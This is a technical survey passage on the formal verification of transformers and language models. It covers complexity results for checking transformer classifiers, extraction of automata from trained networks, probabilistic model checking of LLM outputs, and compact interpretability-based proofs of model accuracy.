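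Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange ask whether a transformer that classifies texts accepts any text. Their hardness proofs use average-hard attention, and the answer depends on what can grow:

| Length of the text | Precision | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| At most n tokens, where n counts in full towards the description | any computable arithmetic | NP-complete |
| At most n tokens, where only the digits of n count | any computable arithmetic | NEXP-complete |
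| Unlimited | fixed number of bits | decidable, NEXP-hard |
| Unlimited | number of bits grows with the logarithm of the length | undecidable |

A transformer that computes with a fixed number of bits can make only a limited number of distinctions. If its position codes repeat periodically, any sufficiently long text it accepts contains pieces that can be removed without changing the answer. So if the transformer accepts any text, it accepts one of at most exponential length, and searching all texts up to that length determines whether it accepts any.

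Because a deployed language model is finite, questions about its next token are decidable by exhaustive search. They are even in NP if the full length of the context window counts toward the input size, because running the model on a proposed prompt shows whether it breaks the requirement. But this only makes a violation easy to confirm. Finding one among 10<sup>4,699</sup> prompts, or proving that none exists, may still require a search that isn't much shorter than an exhaustive one.

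### How a small transformer can check a very long computation

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, prove that the same question is EXPSPACE-complete for transformers with unique-hard attention. Their transformers have no positional encodings, but a layer can restrict each token's attention to earlier tokens or to later ones.

The construction starts with a counter written into the text:

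> 0000a#0001b#0010c#0011b# ... #1111a#

At each #, an attention head finds the previous # and compares the two binary numbers in front of them. The transformer accepts only if every number is one more than the number before it. With N binary digits, the shortest text it accepts has 2<sup>N</sup> blocks, while the size of the transformer grows only polynomially in N. For N = 20, that text is about 23 million symbols long.

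If the counter repeatedly returns to zero and starts again, each pass is a row, and the letter in each block is the content of one cell. Another head attends to the most recent earlier block with the same number, which is the cell in the same column of the previous row. The transformer can therefore compare each cell with that one and with its neighbour in the same row.

These comparisons are enough to check a computation. Suppose each row records the complete memory of a computer with 2<sup>N</sup> cells, and the rules require each row to follow from the previous one by a single step of the computer's program. The transformer then accepts a text only if it is a correct record of a successful run. The transformer only has to check the steps, because the text already contains them. But deciding whether the transformer accepts at least one text requires deciding whether a computation with exponential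 memory succeeds.

Bergsträßer and colleagues show that exponential memory is also enough by translating the transformer into a formula of linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "an a comes directly before every b". The formula is at most exponentially longer than the transformer, and a known algorithm can use memory polynomial in the formula's length to decide whether some text satisfies it.

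### Star-free languages and the size of the automaton

*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) identifies which languages such transformers recognize when each position sees only one side of the text. A star-free language is one built from single symbols by joining strings, combining sets and taking complements, without the "star" operation, which repeats a pattern any number of times. For example, the strings over a and b in which all a's come before all b's form a star-free language, because they are the strings that don't contain "ba". The strings of a's with even length don't form a star-free language, so these transformers can't compute parity, although an automaton with two states can.

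Every star-free language has a finite automaton, so every such transformer has an exact automaton that could in principle be used in a proof. Bergsträßer and colleagues show how enormous this automaton can be, using a computer that counts through all numbers of $2^n$ binary digits, which takes at least $2^{2^n}$ steps. A transformer of size polynomial in $n$ can check the record of this run, and it accepts no text shorter than that record.

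If a finite automaton accepts at least one string, it accepts one shorter than its number of states, because the shortest path to an accepting state never visits a state twice. An automaton for this transformer therefore needs more than $2^{2^n}$ states, which is over $10^{308}$ for $n = 10$. A recurrent network with fixed precision must also be exponentially larger than the transformer, since storing $D$ numbers of $k$ bits each gives it at most $2^{kD}$ states.

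Given the automaton, a program can check in time proportional to the number of transitions whether it accepts any string. The same question is hard for the transformer because its description is so much shorter than the automaton's. Near-discrete states can therefore fall into groups with exact transitions, yet there can be far too many groups to explore, so the third condition can fail even when the first two hold perfectly.

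Bergsträßer and colleagues state these results for "fixed-precision transformers" in the abstract of *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, but their proofs are about unique-hard attention, and it isn't clear that they extend to softmax. The counter relies on looking back to the most recent #, which requires breaking ties to the right. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) finds that finite-precision soft attention is equivalent to unique-hard attention that breaks ties to the left, and that breaking them to the right is more powerful. For transformers that look only at earlier tokens and break ties to the left, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove a smaller upper bound, NEXP. They leave fixed-precision softmax to future work, and Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange also don't know whether their own hardness results hold for softmax.

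Real models may also do things that these idealised ones can't. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) shows that attention with fixed precision can't spread its weight evenly over arbitrarily long texts, but points out that models in use have enough precision to do so at practical lengths. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) notes that hard attention without masking can't decide whether most symbols in a string are a's.

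### Softmax and polynomial equations

If precision can grow with the length of the text, softmax alone is enough to make verification undecidable. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) prove this in *The Counting Power of Transformers* for transformers with two attention layers, no position codes and no masking. These transformers have no information about token order.

The proof relies on the fact that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers (Hilbert's tenth problem). The transformer reads a text with x copies of "a" and y copies of "b" and checks whether x and y solve a given equation.

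Take x² − 2y² = 1, which has the solution x = 3, y = 2. The text "aaabb" with an end marker has six tokens. Uniform attention, which softmax produces when all scores are equal, takes the average over all tokens. If each "a" holds 1 and everything else holds 0, the average is 3/6. To multiply by x again, the feedforward layer keeps the value 3/6 at each "a" and sets it to 0 elsewhere, and the next attention layer averages once more:

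$$\frac{3 \cdot \frac{3}{6}}{6} = \frac{9}{36} = \frac{x^2}{36}$$

The same steps give y²/36 = 4/36, and the end marker, which occurs once, gives 1/36. The equation holds because 9 − 2·4 − 1 = 0.

Two attention layers are enough for every equation, because a system of quadratic equations with more variables can replace any polynomial equation. The transformer accepts at least one text exactly when the equation has a solution, so no algorithm can decide for every such transformer whether it accepts any text. The fractions get longer as the text grows, and a computer with a fixed number of bits would eventually round them. The theorem therefore rules out a general method for texts of every length, but not a method for a deployed model.

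### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some lower bounds on how long verification takes assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT with n variables takes time exponential in n, which has now been refuted. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI, with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026). Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, in *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reports that an internal model found the core algorithm without human input.

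*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives a bound of this kind for deciding whether a ReLU network with d inputs and ℓ layers ever gives a positive output. Known algorithms take time N<sup>(ℓ−1)d</sup>, up to a polynomial factor, where N is the length of the description. The paper proves that, if the hypothesis holds, no algorithm can do substantially better when both d and ℓ grow. That proof is still valid, but because the hypothesis is false, it no longer establishes the bound. This doesn't mean that a faster algorithm is known.

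The NP-hardness results still hold because they don't depend on the hypothesis. They imply that a polynomial-time verifier would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP, and whether such algorithms exist is still an open question. The new 3-SAT algorithms don't necessarily speed up verification, because translating a network into a 3-SAT formula can produce many more variables than the network has units, which can cancel the speedup.

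Classical theorems show, without relying on any unproved assumption, that NEXP-hard and EXPSPACE-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms. So no polynomial-time algorithm can verify every unique-hard-attention transformer or every quantized graph network with a global readout.

### Do trained networks resemble the worst cases?

All these proofs use networks designed to be difficult. Katz and colleagues note that solvers for NP-complete problems often do reasonably well in practice, and that their own solver could ignore many of the ReLUs in the ACAS Xu networks.

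Binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, are the best practical evidence that discreteness makes verification easier. Suppose a unit has weights +1, −1 and +1, takes inputs of +1 (true) or −1 (false), and outputs +1 if the weighted sum is positive. It outputs +1 exactly when at least two of these conditions hold: x₁ is true, x₂ is false, x₃ is true. The whole network can be written as a set of such counting conditions, and a satisfiability (SAT) solver can search for a violation of the property being verified without approximation or rounding. Henzinger and colleagues report that early verifiers of this type handled networks of decent size.

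In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020), Jia and Rinard adapted a SAT solver to handle counting conditions and trained binarized networks to be easy for it to verify. Verification was hundreds to thousands of times faster than exact verification of ordinary networks with the same architecture. Discreteness can therefore make verification much faster, at least for small image classifiers trained with verification in mind.

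With more bits per number, the advantage shrinks. A rounded ReLU is a staircase with many small steps, which the linear methods for ordinary networks handle badly. Henzinger and colleagues tested an improved encoding on a 6-bit classifier of handwritten digits with 52,650 parameters:

| Largest change per pixel | Solved with the older encoding | Solved with the improved encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 100% |
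| 2 | 20.2% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 74.0% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 55.7% |

Most of the improvement on this discrete network came from interval propagation, which identified the parts of each staircase that the solver could ignore. The program solved 318 instances with everything switched on, but only 107 without interval propagation. Verifiers also use this method for continuous networks.

Random noise doesn't seem to remove the hard cases. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear optimisation, can be extremely slow on specially designed problems, but small random changes to the numbers usually make those problems easy. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that the same is not true of exact verification of ReLU networks. However, a hard network with noisy weights is not a trained network, so this doesn't settle how hard verification will be in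 practice.

There is much less practical evidence for transformers. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) describes the work on verifying them as sparse. One ingredient of the undecidability proof seems to be learnable. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues trained small softmax transformers to decide whether the number of b's in a string is at most the k-th power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. The transformers were about 99 percent accurate on strings of up to 500 letters and 94 to 97 percent accurate on strings of 501 to 1,000 letters. But the proof needs polynomials that are exact at every length, and the trained transformers only approximate them, less accurately on longer strings.

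Bergsträßer and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether training can produce very compact transformers. They suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't encode large counters, because those might take less computation to verify. A transformer with a provably short list of near-discrete states would belong to such a class. Those states would form a small automaton, and if a small automaton accepts any input, it accepts a short one.

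## Can a finite model be extracted from a transformer?

Most methods for extracting an automaton from a recurrent network cluster its hidden states, which works because the states are all points in the same space. A transformer's full state includes its stored keys and values, so it grows with every token. In LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, each token adds 2 × 32 × 4,096 = 262,144 numbers. The state has 262,144 dimensions after one token and 524,288 after two, so the two states cannot belong to the same cluster.

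Some researchers therefore group only the vectors at the current token. Others replace the transformer with a recurrent network, or build the finite model from the transformer's outputs instead of its internal states.

### Clustering the vectors at one token

Song, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *LUNA*, collect the outputs of LLaMA's layers at each token, which in the 7-billion-parameter version makes 131,072 numbers. They compress these with principal component analysis, which keeps only the few directions along which the data vary most. Then they group the compressed vectors, either with a grid of equal intervals, as Omlin and Giles did, or with a clustering algorithm. Each group becomes a state of a Markov chain, with transition probabilities that come from counting:

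$$P(i,j) = \frac{\text{observed steps from group } i \text{ to group } j}{\text{observed steps out of group } i}$$

The chain is meant to detect when the model behaves abnormally, for example when it gives false answers. In that case, each state's score is the average truthfulness of the sample answers that passed through it, and a new answer gets the average score of the states it visits. In one example, LLaMA wrongly answers that water vapour is denser than air. The answer scores 0.04, and the state at the word "denser" scores 0.01.

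Song and colleagues tried 180 configurations on three tasks: detecting false answers, text in an unusual style such as Shakespeare's, and text altered to mislead the model. For altered text, the area under the ROC curve reached 83 percent, which means the method ranks a random altered text as more suspicious than a random ordinary one 83 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent.

This may be good enough for a warning system, but it proves nothing about LLaMA. The chain contains only transitions that occurred in the sample, so it isn't an over-approximation. Its transitions also carry no tokens, so it can't represent which prompts a specification covers. The basic problem is that two texts can lead to the same group and still differ in their stored keys and values, and more samples wouldn't solve that.

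### Training a recurrent stand-in

In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) work with BERT, a transformer for classifying texts. BERT reads the whole text at once, and every token attends to the tokens before and after it. Adding a token therefore changes all the other vectors, and no state passes from one token to the next. To get such a state, Zhang and colleagues train a recurrent network to give the same answers as BERT and finish each text with the same summary vector. They then extract an automaton from the recurrent network with the method of Weiss and colleagues.

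They tried this on 16 regular languages, with a separate BERT model for each. Four of them show the range of results:

| Language | BERT classifies correctly | Stand-in agrees with BERT | Automaton agrees with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tomita 3 | 92.2% | 90.0% | 97.3% |
| Tomita 6 | 50.2% | 52.9% | 76.0% |
| Parity | 50.1% | 49.9% | 99.6% |

The automaton matched BERT on every test string whenever BERT had learned the language perfectly. On parity, the stand-in agreed with BERT only half the time, yet the automaton extracted from the stand-in almost always agreed with BERT. If all these figures come from the same strings, the automaton and the stand-in disagree on nearly half of them, so the extraction wasn't faithful. Perhaps BERT gave almost every string the same answer, which even a one-state automaton could match.

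A proof about such an automaton would apply to BERT only with bounds on both the imitation error and the extraction error, and the method provides neither.

### Rewriting attention as a recurrence

Agarwal and colleagues try to derive the finite model, a weighted automaton, from the transformer's equations. Each transition in a weighted automaton carries a number. The automaton scores a string by multiplying the numbers along each path that spells the string and adding up the results, so it can represent probabilities.

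Their first step is to compute attention one token at a time. For a fixed query q, the recurrence keeps the logarithm g of the total weight so far and the weighted average f of the values so far:

$$g_i = \ln\!\left(e^{g_{i-1}} + e^{q\cdot k_i}\right), \qquad f_i = \frac{e^{g_{i-1}} f_{i-1} + e^{q\cdot k_i} v_i}{e^{g_i}}$$

Suppose the first token has score 0 and value 4, and the second has score ln 3 and value 8, which gives them weights of 1 and 3. After the first token, f is 4. After the second, it is (1·4 + 3·8)/4 = 7, the correct average. The printed construction then divides by the total weight again and gets 1.75. Removing this second division repairs the theorem.

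The fixed query is harder to deal with. It comes from the last token, so each new token brings a new query, and the recurrence has to start again from the first token. In the case the theorem covers, a single layer without position codes, the query depends only on which token comes last. A network with a vocabulary of 50,000 could therefore avoid restarting by running 50,000 copies of the recurrence, one for each possible last token. This no longer works in a second layer, where the query depends on all the preceding text.

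### A table of prefixes and suffixes

The second step builds the automaton from a table called a Hankel matrix. It has a row for every prefix and a column for every suffix, and each cell holds the model's output for the two joined together. Here is a corner of the table for parity, where the output is 1 if the number of a's is even:

| Prefix | Empty suffix | Suffix a | Suffix b |
|---|---|---|---|
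| Empty | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first and last rows are identical, so the table has only two independent rows and its rank is 2. By a classical theorem, the rank of the full, infinite table equals the number of states in the smallest weighted automaton for the function, and two states are enough for parity.

A transformer's table may be close to a low-rank table even if its own rank is not low. Agarwal and colleagues use singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, to find the closest table of rank r, which they then convert into an automaton with r states.

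The method limits prefixes and suffixes to θ tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the table has about 2.5 billion cells for θ = 1 and about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> for θ = 2. Working out the transitions requires another table of the same size for each token in the vocabulary.

The error bound applies to strings w of at most θ tokens:

$$|f_A(w) - f_R(w)| \le C\,\eta$$

Here $f_A$ is the automaton's output, $f_R$ is the output of the recurrent form of the transformer, and η measures how far the table is from the closest table of rank r. The theorem doesn't show that η is small for any real model. It gives C as polynomial in θ, r and the vocabulary size, but without a value. C probably also has to depend on the smallest singular value that the method keeps, because the method divides by it, which can turn a small error in the table into a large one in the automaton.

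Even a small bound on the error for each string may be too weak. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion strings of two tokens. If the error on each can be as large as one millionth, the bound allows a total error of 2,500, while the probabilities of all these strings add up to 1.

Building the table also takes more computation than running the transformer on every string the guarantee covers. For θ = 2, the guarantee covers about 2.5 billion strings, but building the table requires running the transformer on 6 × 10<sup>18</sup>. The table would be worth building only if the automaton stayed accurate on much longer strings, which the error bound doesn't cover.

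### Testing whether two distributions match

Agarwal and colleagues also propose a statistical test of whether a language model's outputs follow the same distribution as a given weighted automaton. It needs only samples of the model's text, so it could apply to a full-sized model with any number of layers. The test measures the difference between the two distributions P and Q by

$$\lVert P - Q\rVert_1 = \sum_{x} |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

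If this distance is at most ε, the probabilities of any set of texts under the network and the automaton differ by at most ε/2. For example, if the automaton never produces a slur and ε is 0.1, the network produces one at most 5 percent of the time. This would be a statistical guarantee about the network itself.

According to the theorem, the test accepts when the distance is below ε and rejects when it is above ε, but no finite number of samples can distinguish a distance just below ε from one just above. A correct test needs a gap between the distance below which it must accept and the distance above which it must reject. The theorem also requires an automaton with nonnegative weights, which the table method does not guarantee.

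The formula for the length at which the test cuts off long strings also contains a mistake. Suppose a one-state automaton stops with a probability of 1 percent at each step, so its texts average 99 tokens. For ε = 0.1, the printed formula gives a cutoff of one token, although 98 percent of the texts are longer. The formula uses log(1 − ρ), where ρ is the probability of continuing. The proof seems to need log ρ instead, which gives a cutoff of 339 tokens.

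The number of samples grows almost in proportion to the number of strings no longer than the cutoff. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a cutoff of 339, the test would need about 10<sup>1,589</sup> samples. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that requirements of this kind kept them from trying their approach on real transformers.

### Learning an automaton from a language model's outputs

L\* learns from yes-or-no answers, but a language model gives every string some probability. *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade, 2026) gets yes-or-no answers by applying a truncation rule that developers often use when generating text. At each step, the model may choose only tokens that are at least 5 percent as probable as the most probable one. The answer for a given string is yes if the model can produce it under this rule.

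Nearly all the strings that a model writes are ones it can produce, so they give L\* almost only positive examples, and it learns little from those alone. Bhattamishra and colleagues therefore also record which tokens the rule allows after every prefix. Comparing these tokens with the ones the automaton allows exposes two kinds of mistake, and L\* can learn from either. If the automaton allows a token that the model can't choose, the program follows the automaton to the end of a string containing that token, which the automaton wrongly accepts. If the automaton forbids a token that the model can choose, the program lets the model finish the string, which the automaton wrongly rejects.

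The extraction method was tested on eight-layer transformers trained on 11 regular languages whose automata have 2 to 86 states. For well-trained models on the small Tomita languages, extraction often took less than a second. The 86-state automaton recognizes balanced brackets of four types, nested up to three deep. About 100 sample strings were enough to recover it, while ordinary L\* failed with 1,000.

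As with recurrent networks, extraction found errors that sampling had missed. All the strings sampled from the imperfectly trained models were correct, but the extracted automata revealed incorrect strings that the models could also have generated.

A theorem guarantees that if the strings the model can produce form a regular language, the extracted automaton is, with high confidence, right about all but a fraction ε of the strings the model generates. Extraction takes time polynomial in 1/ε and the number of states, among other things. The guarantee covers the network itself, but only for its typical outputs. If ε is 1 percent, the automaton can miss an output that occurs once in a thousand strings.

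The number of states limits how far this can scale. A poorly trained model's automaton typically has thousands of states, and the program becomes slow after finding about 1,000. The vocabulary of a full-sized language model would slow it down further, since L\* tries every token from every state.

### Large models with a small alphabet

In *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models*, Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco (2026) applied L\* to much larger models by allowing them only 13 symbols: the digits, the minus sign, the decimal point and the letter e. They asked four Qwen3 models, with 4 or 30 billion parameters, for a number between 0 and 1 in scientific notation, and blocked any output that wasn't a correctly formatted number.

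In one experiment, the models could choose any token that fits the format, however improbable. They could therefore produce every string in the format, so the correct automaton, which has nine states, was known in advance. L\* returned automata with seven or eight states, after about 40 seconds for the smaller models and 240 to 300 seconds for the larger ones. These automata all passed a random test with ε = 0.001, but they were all wrong because they accepted strings that aren't correctly formatted numbers. With ε = 0.0001, L\* found the correct automaton for one of the smaller models, but it took 419 seconds.

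A second experiment used one of the larger models with the recommended settings for generating text, which exclude improbable tokens. The model could then produce fewer than 100 different strings. L\* returned an automaton that accepts no strings. It passed the test because the random test strings almost never included one that the model could produce. Such a guarantee depends on where the test strings come from. Bhattamishra and colleagues avoid this failure by sampling the test strings from the model.

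### Checking all likely continuations of one prompt

Another way to get a finite model is to start from a single prompt and limit its continuations to a chosen length. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, build a tree of these continuations. At each step, they keep the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches α or there are k of them, and assign the remaining probability to a dead end. Storm, a probabilistic model checker, then computes the exact probability that a path through the tree has a given property.

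Given the opening words of the novel *Lolita* and five more tokens to generate, Gemma 7B had at least a 33 percent chance of closely matching the original text. The tree for this prompt had 1,823 states, and Storm checked it in less than a second. The largest tree, for Mistral 7B continuing "The player won because" by five tokens, had 260,351 states. It took 6.4 hours to build, and Storm took another 7.2 hours to find a 0.3 percent chance that the text leans towards female terms.

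These results are exact for the tree but only lower bounds for the network. The Mistral tree used α = 0.8, so each step can discard a fifth of the probability. After five steps, up to 67 percent (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>) can be missing, and more if the limit of k = 15 tokens applies first. A result of zero therefore wouldn't show that the network never produces the behavior being checked.

The method of Wadhwa and colleagues avoids this by counting all unexplored probability towards the upper bound. They also prove that no other search order needs fewer runs of the model to settle every response above a given probability. With the same budget, their method identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling-based verifier.

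In both methods, each state is the full text so far, so different texts never share a state, even if the model will treat them alike from then on. The tree keeps growing with every token. Merging texts would keep it smaller, but would require a proof that the model does treat the merged texts alike.

### Language models that choose actions

The state problem disappears if the model keeps no information between steps. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), a language model controls an agent in a small simulated world. At each step, the model gets only a prompt that describes the current situation, and it replies with an action. A fixed random seed ensures that the same prompt always gets the same reply.

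The states then belong to the world, not to the network. The program asks the model for an action in the starting state, adds every state that could result, and repeats this until no new states appear. Storm then computes the exact probability of failure. The three test problems were driving a taxi without running out of fuel, crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, and trading shares without going bankrupt:

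| Problem | Model | States reached | Probability of failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Llama 3.2 3B | 11 | 100% | 13 s |
| Frozen lake | Mistral 7B | 4 | 0% | 0.5 s |
| Frozen lake | Gemma 3 4B | 17 | 96% | 14 s |
| Frozen lake | DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 17 | 98% | 15,276 s |
| Shares | Llama 3.2 3B | 691 | 15% | 678 s |

Nearly all the time went into running the language models. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, took about 15 minutes per state on the lake problem and ran out of time after five hours on the share-trading problem.

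Mistral's perfect score on the lake is less impressive than it looks, because its agent meets the safety requirement by staying within four squares. The lake is a four-by-four grid, and the ice often makes the agent slip sideways. Getting from the start to the goal in the opposite corner means visiting at least seven squares, so the agent never reaches it. The numbers of states and transitions fit a model that always answers "up", which would make the agent slide back and forth along the top edge forever.

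These guarantees are exact and apply to the network itself because the program runs the network on every prompt that can occur. They hold for one wording of the prompt and one random seed, and only if the simulated world is accurate. If a developer changes the wording, the program has to query the network again in every state.

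## What has been proved about transformers through their internal structure?

The exact guarantees in the previous section came from running a language model on every prompt that could occur, which is feasible only when there are few such prompts. Covering many inputs at once requires knowing something about how the network computes its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the algorithm a trained network has learned, and since 2024 several groups have turned such explanations into proofs.

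### The largest of four numbers

For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer with a single attention head and no feedforward layer. There are few enough possible inputs (64<sup>4</sup>, or 16,777,216) to run a model on all of them, which proves its exact accuracy. The average across the models is 99.92 percent. Gross and colleagues looked for proofs that take less computation but give only a lower bound on accuracy.

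All the models work in much the same way. The attention head gives larger numbers more weight, and each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4. For the input 10, 12, 15, 9, the number 15 gets about 97 percent of the attention. The head copies what it attends to, so the model outputs 15.

The first shortcut uses only the form of attention. The right answer is ahead of a given wrong answer exactly when

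$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} e^{s_i} d_i > 0$$

$s_i$ is the attention score of the i-th number, and $d_i$ measures how much attending to that number alone would favour the right answer over the wrong one. Suppose the largest number is m, the last is q, and the other two are a and b. The sum has one term per number, so if we ignore the order of the numbers, its value for m, a, b, q is the average of its values for m, a, a, q and m, b, b, q. If the model is right on both of those inputs, it is also right on m, a, b, q. The proof therefore needs only inputs with at most three different numbers. There are 87,360 ways to choose a largest number, a last number and a smaller third one, and each needs a few checks. These checks also account for the order of the numbers.

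Even shorter proofs use what the model has learned to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. Numbers far below the largest get almost no attention, so the proof groups them together and assumes that each has the worst effect any of them could have. This over-approximation works because attention is close to an all-or-nothing choice.

Like interval propagation, these proofs bound different parts of the model separately, so they can combine worst cases that no single input produces together, which loosens the bound. Gross and colleagues reduce this looseness when two parts depend on the same number. For each value of that number, they move the second part's average effect into the first part, so only the small remainder needs a separate bound.

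| Method | Arithmetic operations (estimate) | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2<sup>47</sup> | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2<sup>25</sup> | 95.3% |
| Group small numbers, with the correction | 2<sup>21</sup> | 70.2% |
| Group small numbers, without the correction | 2<sup>21</sup> | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its accuracy bound is less than 5 percentage points lower. It leaves nearly 800,000 inputs unproved, although the average model fails on only about 13,000. This is a good bound on average accuracy, but a proof like this would not show that a model meets a requirement on every prompt.

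Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof methods. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. Among proofs of the same kind, bounds tended to be tighter for models whose weights fitted the explanation more closely.

### Structureless errors

The attention scores in these models come from a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it can attend to. The rows are nearly identical, because the score depends almost entirely on the number attended to. A single list of 64 scores can therefore replace the table with only a small error.

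The table is a product of four learned matrices, and multiplying them out takes computation that a shorter proof would avoid. Gross and colleagues tried to approximate each matrix separately by its dominant pattern. The remainders were small, but the error bound had to cover the worst possible combination of them. It was therefore orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became trivial.

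Gross and colleagues call such remainders structureless, because they have no known pattern that would rule out the worst case. If 4,096 remainders of size 1 have random signs, their sum is typically around 64, but a proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for 4,096. If a second step overestimates by the same factor of 64, the combined bound is too large by a factor of 4,096. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers. If they are right, understanding the main mechanism better won't stop the overestimates from compounding.

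Errors did not build up in the latch because it pulled its state back into a group at every step. A transformer with near-discrete states could do the same if the worst-case error of one step is smaller than the margin around each group. The models that Gross and colleagues studied do not make this kind of correction.

### Explanations of other small networks

Discrete structure helped more in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), a study of networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Wu and colleagues trained 100 such networks, each with one hidden layer and no attention. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so each network has to handle 14,400 pairs. They found that the weights are built from short lists of vectors, such as five evenly spaced ones, and that applying a rearrangement only reorders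 the vectors in the list.

If a network had exactly this structure, the right answer would have the same lead on all 14,400 pairs, and running the network once would reveal that lead. The proof constructs this ideal network and then bounds how far the trained network's outputs can be from its outputs. On every pair where the lead is larger than this bound, the trained network must also be right.

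The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, while trying every pair took 2.20 seconds. It established an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of the networks but established nothing for about half, often because the network had learned an incomplete or irregular version of the structure. An earlier explanation of the same kind of network gave a bound of 0 percent every time.

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a mechanism with no such groups. Their one-layer transformers add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Attention is fixed at equal weights, so the main difficulty is the feedforward layer, which has 512 ReLU units. The layer approximates an integral by adding up the areas of rectangles under a curve, one for each unit.

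Yip and colleagues used this to bound the layer's error without trying every pair of numbers, in a number of steps proportional to the number of parameters. In their main model, the proved bound was 48 to 70 percent of the size of the integral, while the actual error was 3 to 5 percent. The units are spread roughly evenly around a circle, so the proof can't check one representative per group. Errors from neighbouring rectangles also partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues know no efficient way to prove by how much.

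In all these cases, a person had to find the mechanism and write the proof. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how a crosscoder could supply the explanation automatically. A crosscoder is a small network that learns to describe the activations of many layers with one shared list of features. If the description of layer l − 1 is off by at most $\varepsilon_{l-1}$, the error at layer l satisfies

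$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l$$

where $K_l$ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference and $\tau_l$ is the new error it introduces. If $K_l$ is 5 and each layer adds an error of 1, the bound grows from 1 to 6, 31 and 156 within four layers. In tests on a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories, the method gave useful bounds within single feedforward layers but none for the whole model.

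The same work made the explanation more discrete by penalising crosscoders when several features contribute to one unit. With this penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit in one layer preserved 63 percent of the performance that the full description recovered, compared with 10 percent without the penalty. The strongest feature still contributes a continuous amount, but the proof has fewer interactions to bound.

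Verifiers can also check an explanation directly. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for a circuit, a part of a network that reproduces its behaviour on some task. They use α,β-CROWN to prove that, for every input in a region, the circuit's output stays within a chosen distance of the network's. Circuits found by earlier sampling-based methods could lose this agreement after tiny changes to the input. Hadad and colleagues tested their method only on image models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, write that nobody yet knows how to get informative compact proofs for much larger models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes both lines of work as still limited to small models.

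### Rebuilding a transformer for a solver

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) changes the model itself to make a proof easier. In the main task, each prompt contains an opening single or double quotation mark, and the model has to choose the matching closing mark. The requirement compares only these two tokens, so a model can meet it even if it gives some other word a higher probability.

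Somani keeps a few connections between the model's components and sets the rest to zero. The proof concerns four properties of the remaining circuit over a declared list of prompts:

- Functional equivalence: on every prompt, the circuit makes the same choice as a short reference program.
- Invariance: prompts that differ only in irrelevant text lead to the same choice.
- Edge necessity: for every connection in the circuit, there is a prompt on which removing that connection changes the choice.
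- Robustness: the choice stays the same if each number in the final residual-stream vector changes by up to ε.

If the last step of the model is linear, robustness needs no search. Let m be the lead of the right token, and let u and v be the vectors that turn the final residual stream into scores for the right and the wrong token. The largest safe change is

$$\rho = \frac{m}{\sum_j |u_j - v_j|}$$

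For example, if u − v = (3, −1) and the lead is 0.2, the most harmful change lowers the first number by ε and raises the second by ε. This reduces the lead by 4ε, so the choice stays the same for any ε below 0.05.

With 128 prompts per task, an SMT solver could prove all four properties for a transformer with about 8,000 parameters, both for quotation marks and for a similar task with square and curly brackets. A model the size of GPT-2 small first needed several changes.

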